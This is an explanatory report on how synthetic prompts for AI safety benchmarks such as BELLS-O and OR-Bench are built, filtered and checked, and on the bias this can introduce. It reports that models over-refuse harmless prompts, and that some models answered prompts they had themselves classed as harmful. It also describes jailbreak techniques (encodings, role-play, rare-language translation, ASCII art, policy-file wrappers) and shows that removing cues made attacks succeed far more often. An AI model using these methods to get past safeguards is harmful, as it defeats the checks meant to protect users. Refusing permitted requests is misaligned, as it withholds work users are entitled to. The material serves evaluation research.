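# Synthetic prompts in AI safety benchmarks: how they are checked, and whether paraphrasing removes the generator's fingerprint

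## Safety benchmarks and the prompts they are built from

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to measure how an AI system handles requests that could lead to harm. Most of the prompts ask for help with something dangerous or illegal, such as running a scam or tracking a former partner's phone. Many benchmarks also include harmless requests, to catch systems that refuse too often. Because every system gets the same prompts, researchers can compare systems by their scores, and developers quote the scores when they release a model.

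Some benchmarks test whether a language model refuses. The tester sends the model each prompt, and a person or a second model reads the reply and decides whether the model declined or helped. HarmBench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, works this way. Other benchmarks test a supervisor, or guardrail, which is a separate system that judges whether a prompt or response is harmful so that the application can block the exchange. A supervisor may be a specialised classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, or a general-purpose model asked for a verdict. Scoring a supervisor doesn't require judging a reply, only checking whether the verdict matches the label, harmful or benign, that the benchmark's makers gave the prompt.

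A model that is good at recognizing harmful prompts may not be good at refusing them. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) asked general-purpose models whether prompts were harmful and separately tested whether the same models would answer them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it had correctly classed as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Newer models have since replaced both, but the gap is a good reason to check whether any given safety score measures recognition or refusal.

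### Detection rate and false-positive rate

The detection rate and the false-positive rate measure how well a supervisor judges. The first is the share of harmful samples that it flags, and the second is the share of benign samples that it flags. If a supervisor flags 180 of a benchmark's 200 harmful prompts and 5 of its 100 benign ones, its detection rate is 90% and its false-positive rate is 5%.

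Neither rate means much without the other, since a supervisor that flags every prompt has a perfect detection rate. A false-positive rate that looks small on a benchmark can make a supervisor unusable in practice, where nearly all prompts are harmless. If 10 out of 10,000 prompts in a day are harmful, the supervisor in the example catches 9 of them and raises about 500 false alarms.

### Why benchmark makers use synthetic prompts

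For a long time, people wrote many safety benchmark prompts by hand. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024 and found that about half were hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them. But synthetic prompts, which are test prompts written by a language model, were already becoming more common. Of the 102 datasets released since the start of 2023, 21 consisted entirely of synthetic prompts, and the generator (the model that writes the prompts) was usually some version of GPT-3.5. Other teams used a model to expand a small set of hand-written prompts. The review predates today's generators, which are far stronger.

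The most obvious reason for the change is that it saves labor. The smallest dataset in the review holds 40 prompts, all written by its authors. Datasets with 100,000 or more entries often came from templates or language models, because no research group writes that many by hand. Generating prompts saves only the work of writing them, since someone still has to check whether they are any good.

Coverage is another reason to use synthetic prompts. Many benchmarks reuse old material, and 34 of the 59 datasets that Röttger and colleagues counted for 2024 took some or all of theirs from earlier datasets. But a benchmark maker who wants a hundred good prompts for each type of harm may find plenty for one type and very few for another. A generator can fill the gaps. It can also vary how difficult the prompts are, as *NodeSyn* (2026), a method for producing synthetic test queries, aims to do. The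 paper compares three sets of queries about self-harm: human-written queries, ordinary synthetic queries and NodeSyn queries. Language models responded to the queries, and three guard models judged the resulting exchanges. The guard models flagged 0.07% to 2.08% of the exchanges that began with human-written queries, and 0.56% to 4.21% of those that began with NodeSyn queries. Ordinary synthetic queries did less consistently well. With one guard model they produced slightly fewer flags than the human-written queries, and with another they came within 0.05 of a percentage point of NodeSyn. Synthetic queries are therefore not automatically harder tests, and much depends on how the generator is steered.

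Once a benchmark is public, its prompts can also end up in the training data of the systems it measures, so a high score may reflect memorization. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models on 1,445 prompts, of which 145 were new and the rest came from public collections. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model overall, was right on 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects contamination. However, many of the new prompts disguised a harmful request as corporate business or academic research, so the drop may be due to their subtlety rather than their novelty. Another model, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, did only 6.5 points worse on the new prompts than on the public ones. This is weak evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, but models differ in which disguises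 they miss, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes. In either case, benchmark makers need new prompts, and a generator can supply them.

Finally, some of the material is bad for the people who write it. The nearest well-studied job is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke a model into harmful output to find its weaknesses. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that the work requires people to imagine worst cases, and draws on research into content moderation, where exposure to such material has led to documented post-traumatic stress. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) adds that red-teamers face a risk moderators do not, because they role-play with the model and so help to create the distressing content. *AURA* (2024), an interview study of people who do this sort of work, found that the better testers were at their job, the worse they could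 feel about themselves. One interviewee preferred to work from a ready-made list of prompts because it was comforting to think "I didn't come up with this". This is one person's view, and much of the other evidence is by analogy with moderators, but it makes a fair case for letting a machine write the worst prompts, even if a person must read them afterwards.

### Two doubts about synthetic prompts

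The first concern is that samples may not match their labels. A generator asked for fifty fraud requests will return fifty texts, but some may be vague, harmless or about something else. If these enter the benchmark labelled "harmful", they skew the scores in favour of supervisors that flag too much. If one in twenty of the "harmful" prompts is actually harmless, a flawless supervisor lets those through and gets a detection rate of 95%, while a supervisor that flags everything gets 100%. Other data can be mislabelled too. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) assembled its collection from existing safety datasets and then relabelled them in two phases, with people settling the labels.

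The second doubt is whether the samples favour the model that wrote them. Language models have habits of phrasing and structure, and a generator fingerprint is a statistical regularity of this kind that distinguishes one model's text from that of others. Such text might be easier to judge for a supervisor built on the same model, or on a close relative, than for its rivals. The result would be self-bias, an advantage on test material written by a system's own model family. *UniGuard* (2026), which used an uncensored model to write training examples for a guardrail, raises the more general concern that the examples may carry over the generator's biases. Such a bias in training data makes the guardrail somewhat lopsided, but in a test set it could put the wrong system at the top of the ranking.

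Careful reading can largely settle the first doubt, but it helps much less with the second, because a model may detect regularities that a person cannot see.

### BELLS-O

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) ran into both problems while building the benchmark of supervisors described in *BELLS-O*. They published the paper in June 2026 and a substantially revised version in November. They worked within the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, with a grant from the UK AI Security Institute, and collaborated with the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), which had also produced the 2025 study by Mariaccia and colleagues. They included 28 supervisors according to their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, and 33 from 17 developers in the November version, which covers both specialised guardrails and general-purpose models.

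Someone choosing a supervisor wants to know what it catches, how often it flags harmless prompts, how long it takes and what it costs. Earlier benchmarks mostly left out the last two. According to the project page, CeSIA's *BELLS-O (BELLS Operational)*, the public leaderboard gives detection rate, false-positive rate, latency and cost equal weight by default and lets visitors change the weights. Detection rate alone would be misleading. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, detects 95.3% of jailbreaks, more than any other system in the comparison, but it also flags 81.9% of the benign prompts in the same tests.

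The input set, which tests whether supervisors recognise harmful requests, contains 1,400 prompts. Of these, 1,100 are harmful, 100 for each of eleven categories that range from cyberattacks and privacy violations to self-harm, and 300 are benign. The harmful prompts have three origins:

- 300 hand-written by the authors
- 420 from existing datasets
- 380 synthetic

The authors had planned a split of 30, 40 and 30% in each category, which would have meant 330, 440 and 330 prompts. The actual numbers differ for two of the reasons described above. The authors did not write prompts about harm to minors by hand, on ethical grounds, and the existing datasets did not contain enough prompts for some categories, so they filled the gaps with synthetic prompts. Generating the content-moderation samples took only about 12 hours of computing on a model that the authors hosted themselves.

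Detection scores vary with the origin of the prompts, even when none of them are synthetic. Waibl and colleagues break down the detection rates of 24 supervisors by prompt origin, and all 24 did better on prompts from existing datasets than on hand-written ones. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, for example, detected 97.9% of the former and 91.0% of the latter in a strict mode that counts borderline verdicts as harmful. Leaked test prompts or blunter public prompts could explain this pattern, and the two groups also cover the categories in different proportions. The 6.9-point gap for this model is far smaller than the 57 points that Young measured for a Qwen3Guard model of the same size, which suggests that the disguises in Young's new prompts caused much of that larger gap.

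Small distortions can change the order at the top of this table. On the input set, the leader detects 94.9% of harmful prompts. ministral-3b-2512, a small Mistral model that ranks third among the systems statistically level with the leader, detects 92.9%. About 35% of the harmful prompts are synthetic, so an undeserved advantage of six percentage points on those prompts alone would raise a supervisor's overall rate by about two points, enough to close that gap. The benign set gives an even coarser measurement, because with 300 prompts, a supervisor that raises no false alarms might still have a true false-positive rate of up to 1.3%.

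The output set tests whether supervisors recognise harmful responses. It has 1,300 prompt-response pairs, 1,000 harmful and 300 benign, and leaves out the hate speech category. The set is fully synthetic, so it has no human-written samples to compare with the generated ones.

The third set, built for jailbreaks, has 6,406 samples. A jailbreak sample takes a plain request, called the base prompt, and wraps or transforms it to get past a model's refusals or a supervisor. The authors used 13 techniques, including encodings, role-play and translation into languages that are rare in training data, and made up to nine samples from each of 620 harmful base prompts. The set also has benign requests in jailbreak form, which a supervisor should let through. Because many samples share a base prompt, the total overstates the variety, and the authors widen their margins of error to allow for this. A flaw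 in one base prompt can also carry over to every sample made from it.

In June, Waibl and colleagues acknowledged a limitation related to each of the two doubts. For the labels, they had checked random sub-samples of the synthetic material themselves and inferred the quality of the rest from those. They had not used multi-rater annotation, in which several people judge each sample independently and their agreement is measured. Whether a sample was unambiguously harmful therefore rested on the researchers' own judgement.

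The other limitation concerned the fingerprint. In an early run, a Mistral supervisor scored a suspicious 97% on a benchmark whose synthetic samples came from another Mistral model, so the authors had a different model reword those samples. The Mistral supervisor's score then fell, while the others hardly changed. The authors' evidence that the rewording had worked was this score shift (a change in benchmark scores after a change in the prompts). They had not run a fingerprint probe, which would test directly whether the text still reveals its generator, without relying on the supervisors' scores. The November version reports more checks on both points, but still no multi-rater annotation or independent probe.

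## How synthetic harmful prompts and jailbreak samples are made

Most pipelines for synthetic safety prompts have similar stages, and errors can enter at every one. The makers list the kinds of harm the benchmark should cover (a taxonomy) and collect seed prompts or written definitions for each kind. A generator uses these to write new prompts. Software removes duplicates, and a model or a person chooses which remaining prompts to keep. If the benchmark also tests jailbreaks, the makers then turn the plain prompts into jailbreak samples.

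Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) built an early set of synthetic harmful prompts for *Jailbroken*, a study of why jailbreaks still work on safety-trained models. To add to the 32 harmful prompts they had taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, they asked GPT-4 for 20 new prompts at a time, 25 times, with the original 32 as examples. They removed prompts that were too similar to others, which cut the 500 results to 338. They then dropped every prompt that GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude v1.3 would answer without a jailbreak, and kept 317.

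Keeping only prompts that GPT-4 refused made sense for testing jailbreaks, because you can't tell whether a jailbreak works on a prompt the model answers anyway. But GPT-4 had also written the prompts and helped filter them, and it was one of the models tested. Its refusal rate on the plain prompts was 100% by design, so it can't be used to estimate how often GPT-4 refuses harmful requests in general. The authors also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had no part in the filtering, so its refusal rate wasn't fixed in advance.

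### Taxonomy and seeds

A benchmark can't measure a kind of harm that its taxonomy leaves out, and an uneven taxonomy skews the average. When Waibl and colleagues looked for a taxonomy to use in BELLS-O, they found some with several entries for cyberattacks and only one for assault, drug offences and harassment together. A supervisor's average over such a list depends far more on cyberattacks than on assault. Three of BELLS-O's eleven categories come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The other eight come from the team's review of earlier taxonomies.

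Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) built *SafetyFlow*, a system of seven AI agents that creates a safety benchmark automatically. They first tried to have language models propose the benchmark's categories, but the categories changed from one run to the next and left gaps, so they merged the taxonomies of existing benchmarks instead. This gives better coverage, but the new benchmark also inherits any gaps that the existing ones share.

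For the benchmark in *Beyond Binary Labels*, a Tencent team (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 204 provisions from official safety guidelines published in the European Union, the United States, China and elsewhere. A language model merged them into 84 labels, and safety experts revised the result. Each label has a written specification that defines the harm and lists what is forbidden and what is allowed. The generator works from this specification instead of examples someone chose, so the prompts depend on how well the model drafted it. The authors acknowledge that rare or new harms may be missing.

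BELLS-O uses seeds to generate its synthetic prompts. In ten of the eleven categories, the seeds are prompts the authors wrote by hand. They wrote none for harm to minors, so those seeds come from an existing dataset. The authors limited hand-written prompts to 30% of each category to keep their own background from shaping the benchmark too much. But in each of those ten categories, at least 60 of the 100 prompts are either hand-written by the authors or generated from their hand-written prompts.

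### Generation

Many models refuse to write harmful requests, which limits the choice of generator. Wei and colleagues could still use GPT-4 in 2023, but Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) ruled it out for *OR-Bench* because its safety training stops it from producing such content. They used Mixtral 8x7B, a less restricted model from the French company Mistral. SafetyFlow uses uncensored models to add text to categories that have few prompts, and the one named in the paper is also built on a Mistral model. BELLS-O uses Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition, another uncensored Mistral derivative.

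So three separate teams used generators from the same family. Any self-bias in favour of Mistral supervisors could then affect several benchmarks, and agreement between their rankings would be weaker evidence than it looks. Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2, which avoids this overlap, but two of the eleven models in their main comparison are also from DeepSeek.

In BELLS-O, the generator first reads the seeds for a category, groups them into subtypes, writes five examples that cover most of the range, and turns all this into an instruction document. It then follows that document to write prompts in batches of 15. From the second batch on, it also receives all earlier prompts as a list of prohibited ideas and must plan new directions before it writes. Software rejects any reply without such a plan. Four batches give 60 prompts per category, but the generator wrote about 100 for each of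 two categories that needed more synthetic prompts, harm to minors and academic and professional dishonesty.

A mistake in the planning step affects every batch. If the model misses a subtype among the seeds, the instruction document won't mention it, and the generator is unlikely to produce it otherwise. The prohibited list prevents repetition, since a model given the same request four times tends to return the same ideas. Cui and colleagues also found repetition within single requests when they asked for 50 prompts at once, so they settled on 20. But a long prohibited list may also push the generator towards stranger or less clearly harmful requests in later batches. Each generated prompt must be between 5 and 25 words long, so the synthetic part of BELLS-O shows little about harmful requests inside long documents or code.

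The BELLS-O team has since developed this pipeline into a new one called REDACT, which differs in most respects.

### Duplicates and selection

Near-duplicates make a benchmark look larger than it is. A supervisor that misses one prompt will probably miss four near-copies of it too, so counting all five as separate tests makes the margin of error too narrow.

Wei and colleagues compared the distinctive words in each pair of prompts. SafetyFlow compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and treats two prompts as duplicates if their similarity is above 0.75. It needs a fast method because it starts with about two million texts, of which 48% come from existing datasets, 31% from language models and 21% from websites. The process takes four days and leaves 23,446 prompts. The paper describes it as free of human intervention, which is true of the run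 itself, but people chose the 0.75 threshold. When left alone, the agents usually set it at 0.9, which kept too many similar prompts. However, a lower threshold can remove prompts that ask for different things but are similar in meaning because they share a topic.

In BELLS-O, Claude Haiku 4.5 does most of the filtering. After software removes exact duplicates, Haiku cuts each pool of 60 prompts to 40. It selects for clarity, realism and distinctness, groups prompts that share a core idea, and spreads its selection over 10 to 12 themes. A script then checks the selection. If Haiku has selected two prompts that it had marked as duplicates, the script keeps only the one with the lower number. If fewer than 40 prompts remain, for this or any other reason, the script adds the highest-numbered prompts that Haiku hadn't selected. This can bring back prompts that Haiku rejected as vague or repetitive,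 but people can remove them again when they choose the final 30 from the 40, or a larger number in the two categories with a larger synthetic share. In all, about 740 raw prompts become 380, which another model then rewords to hide the generator's style.

Li and colleagues rewrite weak prompts, whereas BELLS-O discards them. Their generator writes ten prompts at a time for a given label, in Chinese and English, as single questions and longer conversations, and at three levels of difficulty. A second model, the inspector, grades each prompt as high quality, acceptable or poor, and rewrites the poor ones. This produced DiagBase, a set of 2,401 prompts. People reviewed 336 of them and judged 324 suitable. Rewriting keeps difficult categories from shrinking, but it adds the inspector's habits of phrasing to the benchmark along with the generator's.

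OR-Bench tests over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. Mixtral wrote up to 2,000 toxic seeds for each of ten categories and rewrote each seed as five prompts that were supposed to be harmless. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro then judged the prompts, which were kept if at least two of the three models labelled them safe. A small Mistral model answered each rejected prompt, and the prompt was restored if the judges found the answer harmless. The final set has about 80,000 prompts. Cui and colleagues estimate that at most 1.8% of these are actually toxic, based on 100 prompts that people also labelled.

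They had also tried Claude 3 Opus as a judge, but it labelled so many prompts toxic that it agreed with Llama only 56% of the time and with Gemini 53%. GPT-4 agreed with those two 82% and 83% of the time. They left Claude out as too conservative. It may well have been, but leaving it out means that the three remaining judges agree partly because the authors chose judges that agree. A vote can catch an error made by one model but not an error made by all three, and shared errors are harder to notice without the dissenting model.

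### From base prompts to jailbreak samples

The BELLS-O jailbreak set starts from 720 base prompts, 620 harmful and 100 benign, which come from the hand-written and synthetic parts of the input set. It excludes prompts from existing datasets, which were often too wordy or indirect for automatic processing, and hate speech, which mostly consists of statements rather than requests. As a result, the synthetic share of the harmful prompts rises from about 35% in the input set to 56% (350 of 620). A flaw in the synthetic prompts would therefore matter more in the jailbreak set, even before any jailbreak technique is applied.

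The 13 techniques fall into three families: obfuscating the text, framing the request psychologically, and hiding it among harmless material. Eight techniques each have their own slot. The five psychological ones share a ninth because a language model has to write a scenario for each sample, which takes the most resources. Each slot holds one sample per base prompt, so the 720 base prompts yield at most 720 × 9 = 6,480 samples.

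The set contains 6,406 samples, because 74 translations into languages that are rare in training data failed a quality check even after five attempts. Waibl and colleagues attribute this to the translating model's weakness in those languages. That can't be the only cause, because 73 of the failures were translations of harmful prompts and only one was of a benign prompt. If it were, about ten of the 100 benign prompts should have failed too. Perhaps the model softened some harmful requests, or perhaps the check was stricter with them. Few samples are missing compared with the whole set, but they include 12% of the harmful prompts meant for translation into these languages, and they may not be typical of the rest.

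Simple scripts produce most of the obfuscated samples, and these are reliable, though not always readable. When a language model produces them instead, it can garble, weaken or drop the request, yet the sample is still labelled "harmful". The authors filtered out such samples automatically and say they preferred losing good samples to keeping bad ones. They didn't record how many they rejected, so nobody can tell how much the filters shaped the remaining set.

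Li and colleagues did keep count. For DiagAttack, the companion set to DiagBase, a generator works a plain harmful request into a complex and otherwise ordinary task. Another model checks the result, and if it rejects the sample, it returns a reason and the generator tries again, up to three rounds in all. They started with 1,811 pairs of a request and a task:

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Skipped because a model refused or gave unusable output | 74 |
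| Accepted in the first round | 991 |
| Accepted in the second round | 474 |
| Accepted in the third round | 101 |
| Never accepted | 171 |

More than a third of the accepted samples needed at least one revision. A typical reason for rejection was that the generator had made the harmful request harmless, which would have left a mislabelled sample in the set. Further filtering and translation reduced the 1,566 accepted samples to 1,088. All eleven models in the main comparison gave unsafe responses 1.9 to 8.4 times as often on DiagAttack as on DiagBase.

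Shared base prompts are a bigger problem in BET, another jailbreak collection on which Waibl and colleagues test supervisors. Its 9,069 samples come from applying 843 combinations of techniques to just ten harmful requests and one benign one. A supervisor that doesn't recognise one of the ten requests as harmful may therefore miss hundreds of samples for that single reason. Waibl and colleagues put the design effect at about 53, meaning the variance of a detection rate on BET is about 53 times what the same number of unrelated prompts would give. The median design effect for their own jailbreak set, which has 620 harmful base prompts, is 1.8.

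### When a model's behaviour decides which prompts survive

Several of these pipelines keep or drop a prompt based on how a model responded to it. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) based their method on this kind of selection. They ran existing attack algorithms against four small open models, using 200 harmful goals from HarmBench, and collected the resulting prompts in a large pool. They then selected 500 according to how many of the four models each prompt jailbroke. The table compares this method with the other designs.

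| Prompt set | Source of the prompts | What a prompt needs in order to stay | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 both refuse it | 317 |
| OR-Bench, full set (Cui and colleagues) | Mixtral 8x7B | A majority of three judge models finds it, or an answer to it, safe | 80,000 |
| OR-Bench, hard set | The full set | At least three large models refuse it | about 1,000 |
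| SafetyFlow (Zhu and colleagues) | Existing datasets, websites, language models | It draws a harmful reply in a test on randomly chosen models | 23,446 |
| Jailbreak Distillation (Zhang and colleagues) | Attack algorithms run on four models | It jailbreaks as many of the four as possible | 500 |
| DiagBase (Li and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | An inspector accepts or rewrites it | 2,401 |
| BELLS-O, synthetic inputs (Waibl and colleagues) | Dolphin Mistral 24B | Claude Haiku 4.5 selects it and people confirm it | 380 |

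Selecting prompts this way is reasonable because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, current models easily recognise blunt requests, and a benchmark full of them would give every model a high score. But once a model has influenced the selection, its score is no longer comparable with the others'. Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of all the candidates, and the prompts it refuses are *k* times as likely as the average candidate to end up in the benchmark. It will then refuse a share *k* × *r* of the finished set. If the model's refusals were used to pick the prompts, *k* can be very large.

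OR-Bench shows how large this effect can be. Its hard set contains harmless prompts that at least three leading models refused. Cui and colleagues name six models as examples of those they used, including Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus refuses 9.0% of the full set and 91.0% of the hard set, so *k* is about ten. Part of this increase reflects real difficulty, since the refusal rate of Mistral Large, which isn't among the six, also rose from 1.4% to 9.7%.

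But difficulty doesn't explain why the order changes. An early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refuses 34.7% of the full set, nearly four times as much as Claude 3 Opus, but only 57.4% of the hard set. It refuses many harmless prompts, but often not the same ones as the models used to select the hard set. The Llama 2 family shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The 70B version refuses slightly less than the two smaller versions on the full set and more than both on the hard set, and it's the only one of the three among the six named models. Cui and colleagues suspect that the construction of the hard set caused this. They also warn that the hard set exaggerates refusal rates and that the full set is closer to normal use. Claude 3 Opus looks far more prone to over-refusal than the early GPT-3.5 Turbo on the hard set, even though it refuses far less on the full set.

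One remedy is to select prompts using one group of models (the development models) and test them on another. Zhang and colleagues did this with ten test models that had no part in the selection. 500 prompts chosen at random from the pool succeeded 53.1% of the time on average, and the 500 that had succeeded against the most development models did so 81.8% of the time.

However, the hardest prompts separated fewer models. With random selection, the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap for 39 of the 45 pairs of models, but this fell to 32 pairs with the hardest prompts, because most of them succeeded against most models. Choosing the hardest prompts also left 22.5% of the original goals without any prompt, compared with 5% under random selection. A more balanced rule, which took the most successful prompt for each goal in turn, covered every goal and separated 38 pairs, with an average success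 rate of 73.3%. That rule seems the better choice for a benchmark meant to rank systems.

Holding out a group of test models doesn't remove the problem entirely, because some of them may be related to the models that selected the prompts. To check, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark without the Llama development models and then without the Gemma one. The attack success rates of four related test models fell by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points, and none of the four moved by more than one rank. A slight family effect would lower the rates, but so would using fewer development models, which makes the prompts less effective in general. Either way, the effect is far smaller than the one in OR-Bench. This is decent evidence that it matters much more whether a tested model takes part in the selection than whether one of its relatives does.

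Waibl and colleagues are stricter and left out jailbreaks that an algorithm has optimised against a particular model, on the grounds that a supervisor's score would then partly reflect the model that the attack was built on. However, they used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the supervisors tested in the benchmark, to help choose their synthetic prompts. They chose it because it would rank explicitly harmful prompts, a task that more restrictive models tend to refuse.

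Haiku's influence is less direct than that of the models in OR-Bench, and it works in the opposite direction. Haiku selected prompts for clarity, realism and variety, not by whether it would flag them. But the prompts it rates as clear may also be easier for it to detect as harmful, in which case the selection raises its detection rate. If Haiku would flag 36 of 60 candidates and all 36 were among the 40 it kept, its detection rate on the synthetic prompts would rise from 60% to 90% before people made the final choice. Such a perfect overlap is very unlikely, especially since Haiku also had to remove duplicates and cover many themes. Still, the authors say they can't rule out that it favoured prompts that are easy for Claude models, and the two Claude supervisors do score much higher on the synthetic prompts than on the others.

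A selector from outside the tested group would avoid the question of whether Haiku's selection favoured Haiku, if the authors could find one that is both capable and willing. Otherwise, they could run all the supervisors on the rejected prompts too. If Haiku's detection rate drops much more than the other supervisors' from the selected prompts to the rejected ones, the selection has favoured Haiku.

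## What makes a generated sample valid

A benchmark score is useful only if it supports the claim people make with it, such as "this supervisor catches most harmful requests". Psychologists call this construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, which could be data or an argument about the design. Most papers (78.2%) defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example. Language models wrote at least some of the test items in 31.2% of the benchmarks. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

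Construct validity describes a benchmark as a whole, but flaws in individual samples can undermine it. Five properties matter for every sample, and a sixth matters for jailbreak samples.

| Property | What it requires | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | A "harmful" sample is harmful, a "benign" one harmless | Supervisors lose points for correct verdicts |
| Category fit | The sample belongs to the kind of harm it is filed under | The overall rate is right, but the category rates are off |
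| Realism | Someone might actually send it | Scores may not carry over to real use |
| Distinctness | It differs in substance from the other samples | One strength or weakness counts several times |
| Suitable difficulty | Some of the systems get it right and others don't | The sample can't separate the systems |
| Survival of the request | A jailbreak sample still contains the original request | The label describes a request that is no longer there |

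A sample can have some of these properties and lack others. A request for help faking a degree certificate can be correctly labeled harmful but misfiled under privacy. Misfiling matters most when a benchmark reports results by category. In BELLS-O, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 detects 64.6% of all harmful prompts but only 38.2% of those about self-harm. Each category has 100 prompts, so a few misfiled ones wouldn't explain that gap, but they could create or hide a smaller one.

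Two of the BELLS-O authors approved every prompt in the input set. Waibl and colleagues required each prompt to be unambiguously harmful or benign and to fit its category. A harmful prompt also had to involve an identifiable harm to a person, group or institution, and its intent had to be clearly visible. Some labels are still debatable. One of the published examples of harmful sexual content asks how to avoid being recognised at a group sex event. It is hard to say whom an answer would harm, so it seems defensible for a supervisor to let the prompt through.

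Requiring visible intent also makes the prompts less realistic. Someone planning a fraud has good reason to hide it, so the rule excludes many of the requests a supervisor will receive in practice. The authors also left out borderline prompts, which makes the labels more reliable but means that the false-positive rates apply only to clearly harmless prompts. They expect borderline prompts to raise those rates for both specialised and general-purpose supervisors, but they haven't measured this.

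### Harmful intent, accuracy and attack success

Waibl and colleagues label a harmless request, such as one for a recipe, as benign even when it is wrapped as a jailbreak, because they want to test whether supervisors detect harmful intent rather than adversarial form. Without such samples, a supervisor could get a perfect score by flagging every prompt that looks unusual. Some systems come fairly close to doing that. On benign prompts in jailbreak form, the median false-positive rate is 50.4% for dedicated attack detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose models.

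The harmless label is easiest to defend for translations, since a harmless question in Zulu may come from someone who speaks Zulu. Yet LLM Guard flags 36.4% of the harmless prompts in rare languages, and Lakera Guard flags 20.2%. The label is harder to defend when the wrapper is an attack on the system. Some samples put the request inside structured text that is formatted as a policy file and meant to cancel the model's safety rules. Ordinary users don't ask for recipes that way, but an attacker might, to test the wrapper before using it for something worse. The median supervisor flags 46% of the harmless requests in structured text, and a company might want some of those alarms. An overall false-positive rate counts them the same as alarms about Zulu, so the paper's separate figures for each technique are more informative.

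BELLS-O doesn't apply the intent rule everywhere. It also includes two public datasets of prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to hijack an application. Many injections in the dataset from the company deepset would do little harm, but they still count as attacks. The general-purpose models had to classify each text as harmful or not, so reasonably labeling a mild injection harmless counted as a miss. None of them detected more than 50% of this dataset's attacks, while PIGuard, a dedicated detector, caught 85.2%. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and say a prompt written for injections might narrow the gap.

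A harmful response may give instructions for something dangerous and get them wrong. Waibl and colleagues didn't check the facts in their output set, partly because they lack the expertise and partly because they see a supervisor's task as classifying intent and type of content. This is reasonable for self-harm, where an incorrect dose can be as dangerous as a correct one. It also avoids judging supervisors on factual accuracy, since a small classifier can hardly verify chemistry.

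One objection to labeling harm without considering accuracy is that a detection rate then gives the same weight to a weapon recipe that works and one that doesn't. That difference matters to anyone estimating how much harm a supervisor prevents. Li and colleagues at Tencent judge a response's safety against a list of specific harms and score its usefulness separately, with factual correctness as part of usefulness. This design is better where experts can check the facts, because it doesn't combine accuracy and harm in one label.

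The BELLS-O output set also has a realism problem. The generator was instructed to put harm above relevance, and the later rewording removed hedges it had left in. A real model that fails to refuse may well answer with more warnings and less enthusiasm. Supervisors' average detection rate is higher on the output set than on the input set in nine of the ten categories the two share. Overstated harm could be one reason, but responses also give supervisors more text to judge, and the output average excludes one weak system.

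The paper doesn't require an attack to succeed either. It argues that a supervisor should block anything that could be dangerous, whether or not the jailbreak would have worked. Success also depends on the target model, so labels based on it would go out of date with each new release, and one supervisor may protect many different models.

However, ignoring whether attacks succeed makes some results hard to interpret. The median supervisor detects only 11.6% of harmful prompts drawn as ASCII art, the lowest rate for any technique. BELLS-O draws the whole prompt this way, whereas the published attack it cites draws only the sensitive words. Missing these prompts does no harm if no model can read them, but if some models can, this is probably the most serious gap in the comparison. Only running the samples on target models would show which is true.

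In the original adversarial suffix attack, an algorithm searches for a string of nonsense that makes a particular model comply. BELLS-O imitates the look of these strings without running the search. The median supervisor detects 90.2% of the resulting prompts, which shows that supervisors can handle some noise after a readable request, but not that they could handle an optimised suffix.

Labelling by intent still seems right for a benchmark of supervisors. A second label could record which of several target models answered each sample, so that users could see which misses matter. Someone would then have to check that the answered samples still contained the original request, since a model may answer a jailbreak sample only because it has lost its harmful part, and that should not count as a successful attack.

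### Blunt prompts

Some prompts are so blunt that every current system catches them. These prompts don't change the ranking, but they shrink the differences between the systems' scores. If half of a benchmark consists of such prompts, a ten-point gap on the other half becomes a five-point gap overall.

Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) made a case for blunt prompts in *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS*. They wrote 100 plainly dangerous requests and tested 15 models on them. Llama 2 13B and Claude 2.1 gave no unsafe responses, while Dolly v2 12B answered 69% of the prompts unsafely when it had no system prompt. They say the set has "negative predictive power", meaning that a failure reveals a problem but a perfect score doesn't show that a model is safe. They concede that real users may rarely write this way. Blunt prompts are therefore useful as a minimum test but poor for ranking models, and prompts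 that distinguished between models in 2023 may no longer do so today.

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026), of the data-labelling company Labelbox, examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely used sets of harmful prompts. They found that openly incriminating phrases such as "without getting caught" recur far more often than they would expect from real attackers. When they removed such cues, the average success rate of the HarmBench prompts against ten models rose from 10.55% to 79.10%. They also moved some requests into invented settings, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of the wording alone, but it is large enough to suggest that many refusals depend on blunt phrasing.

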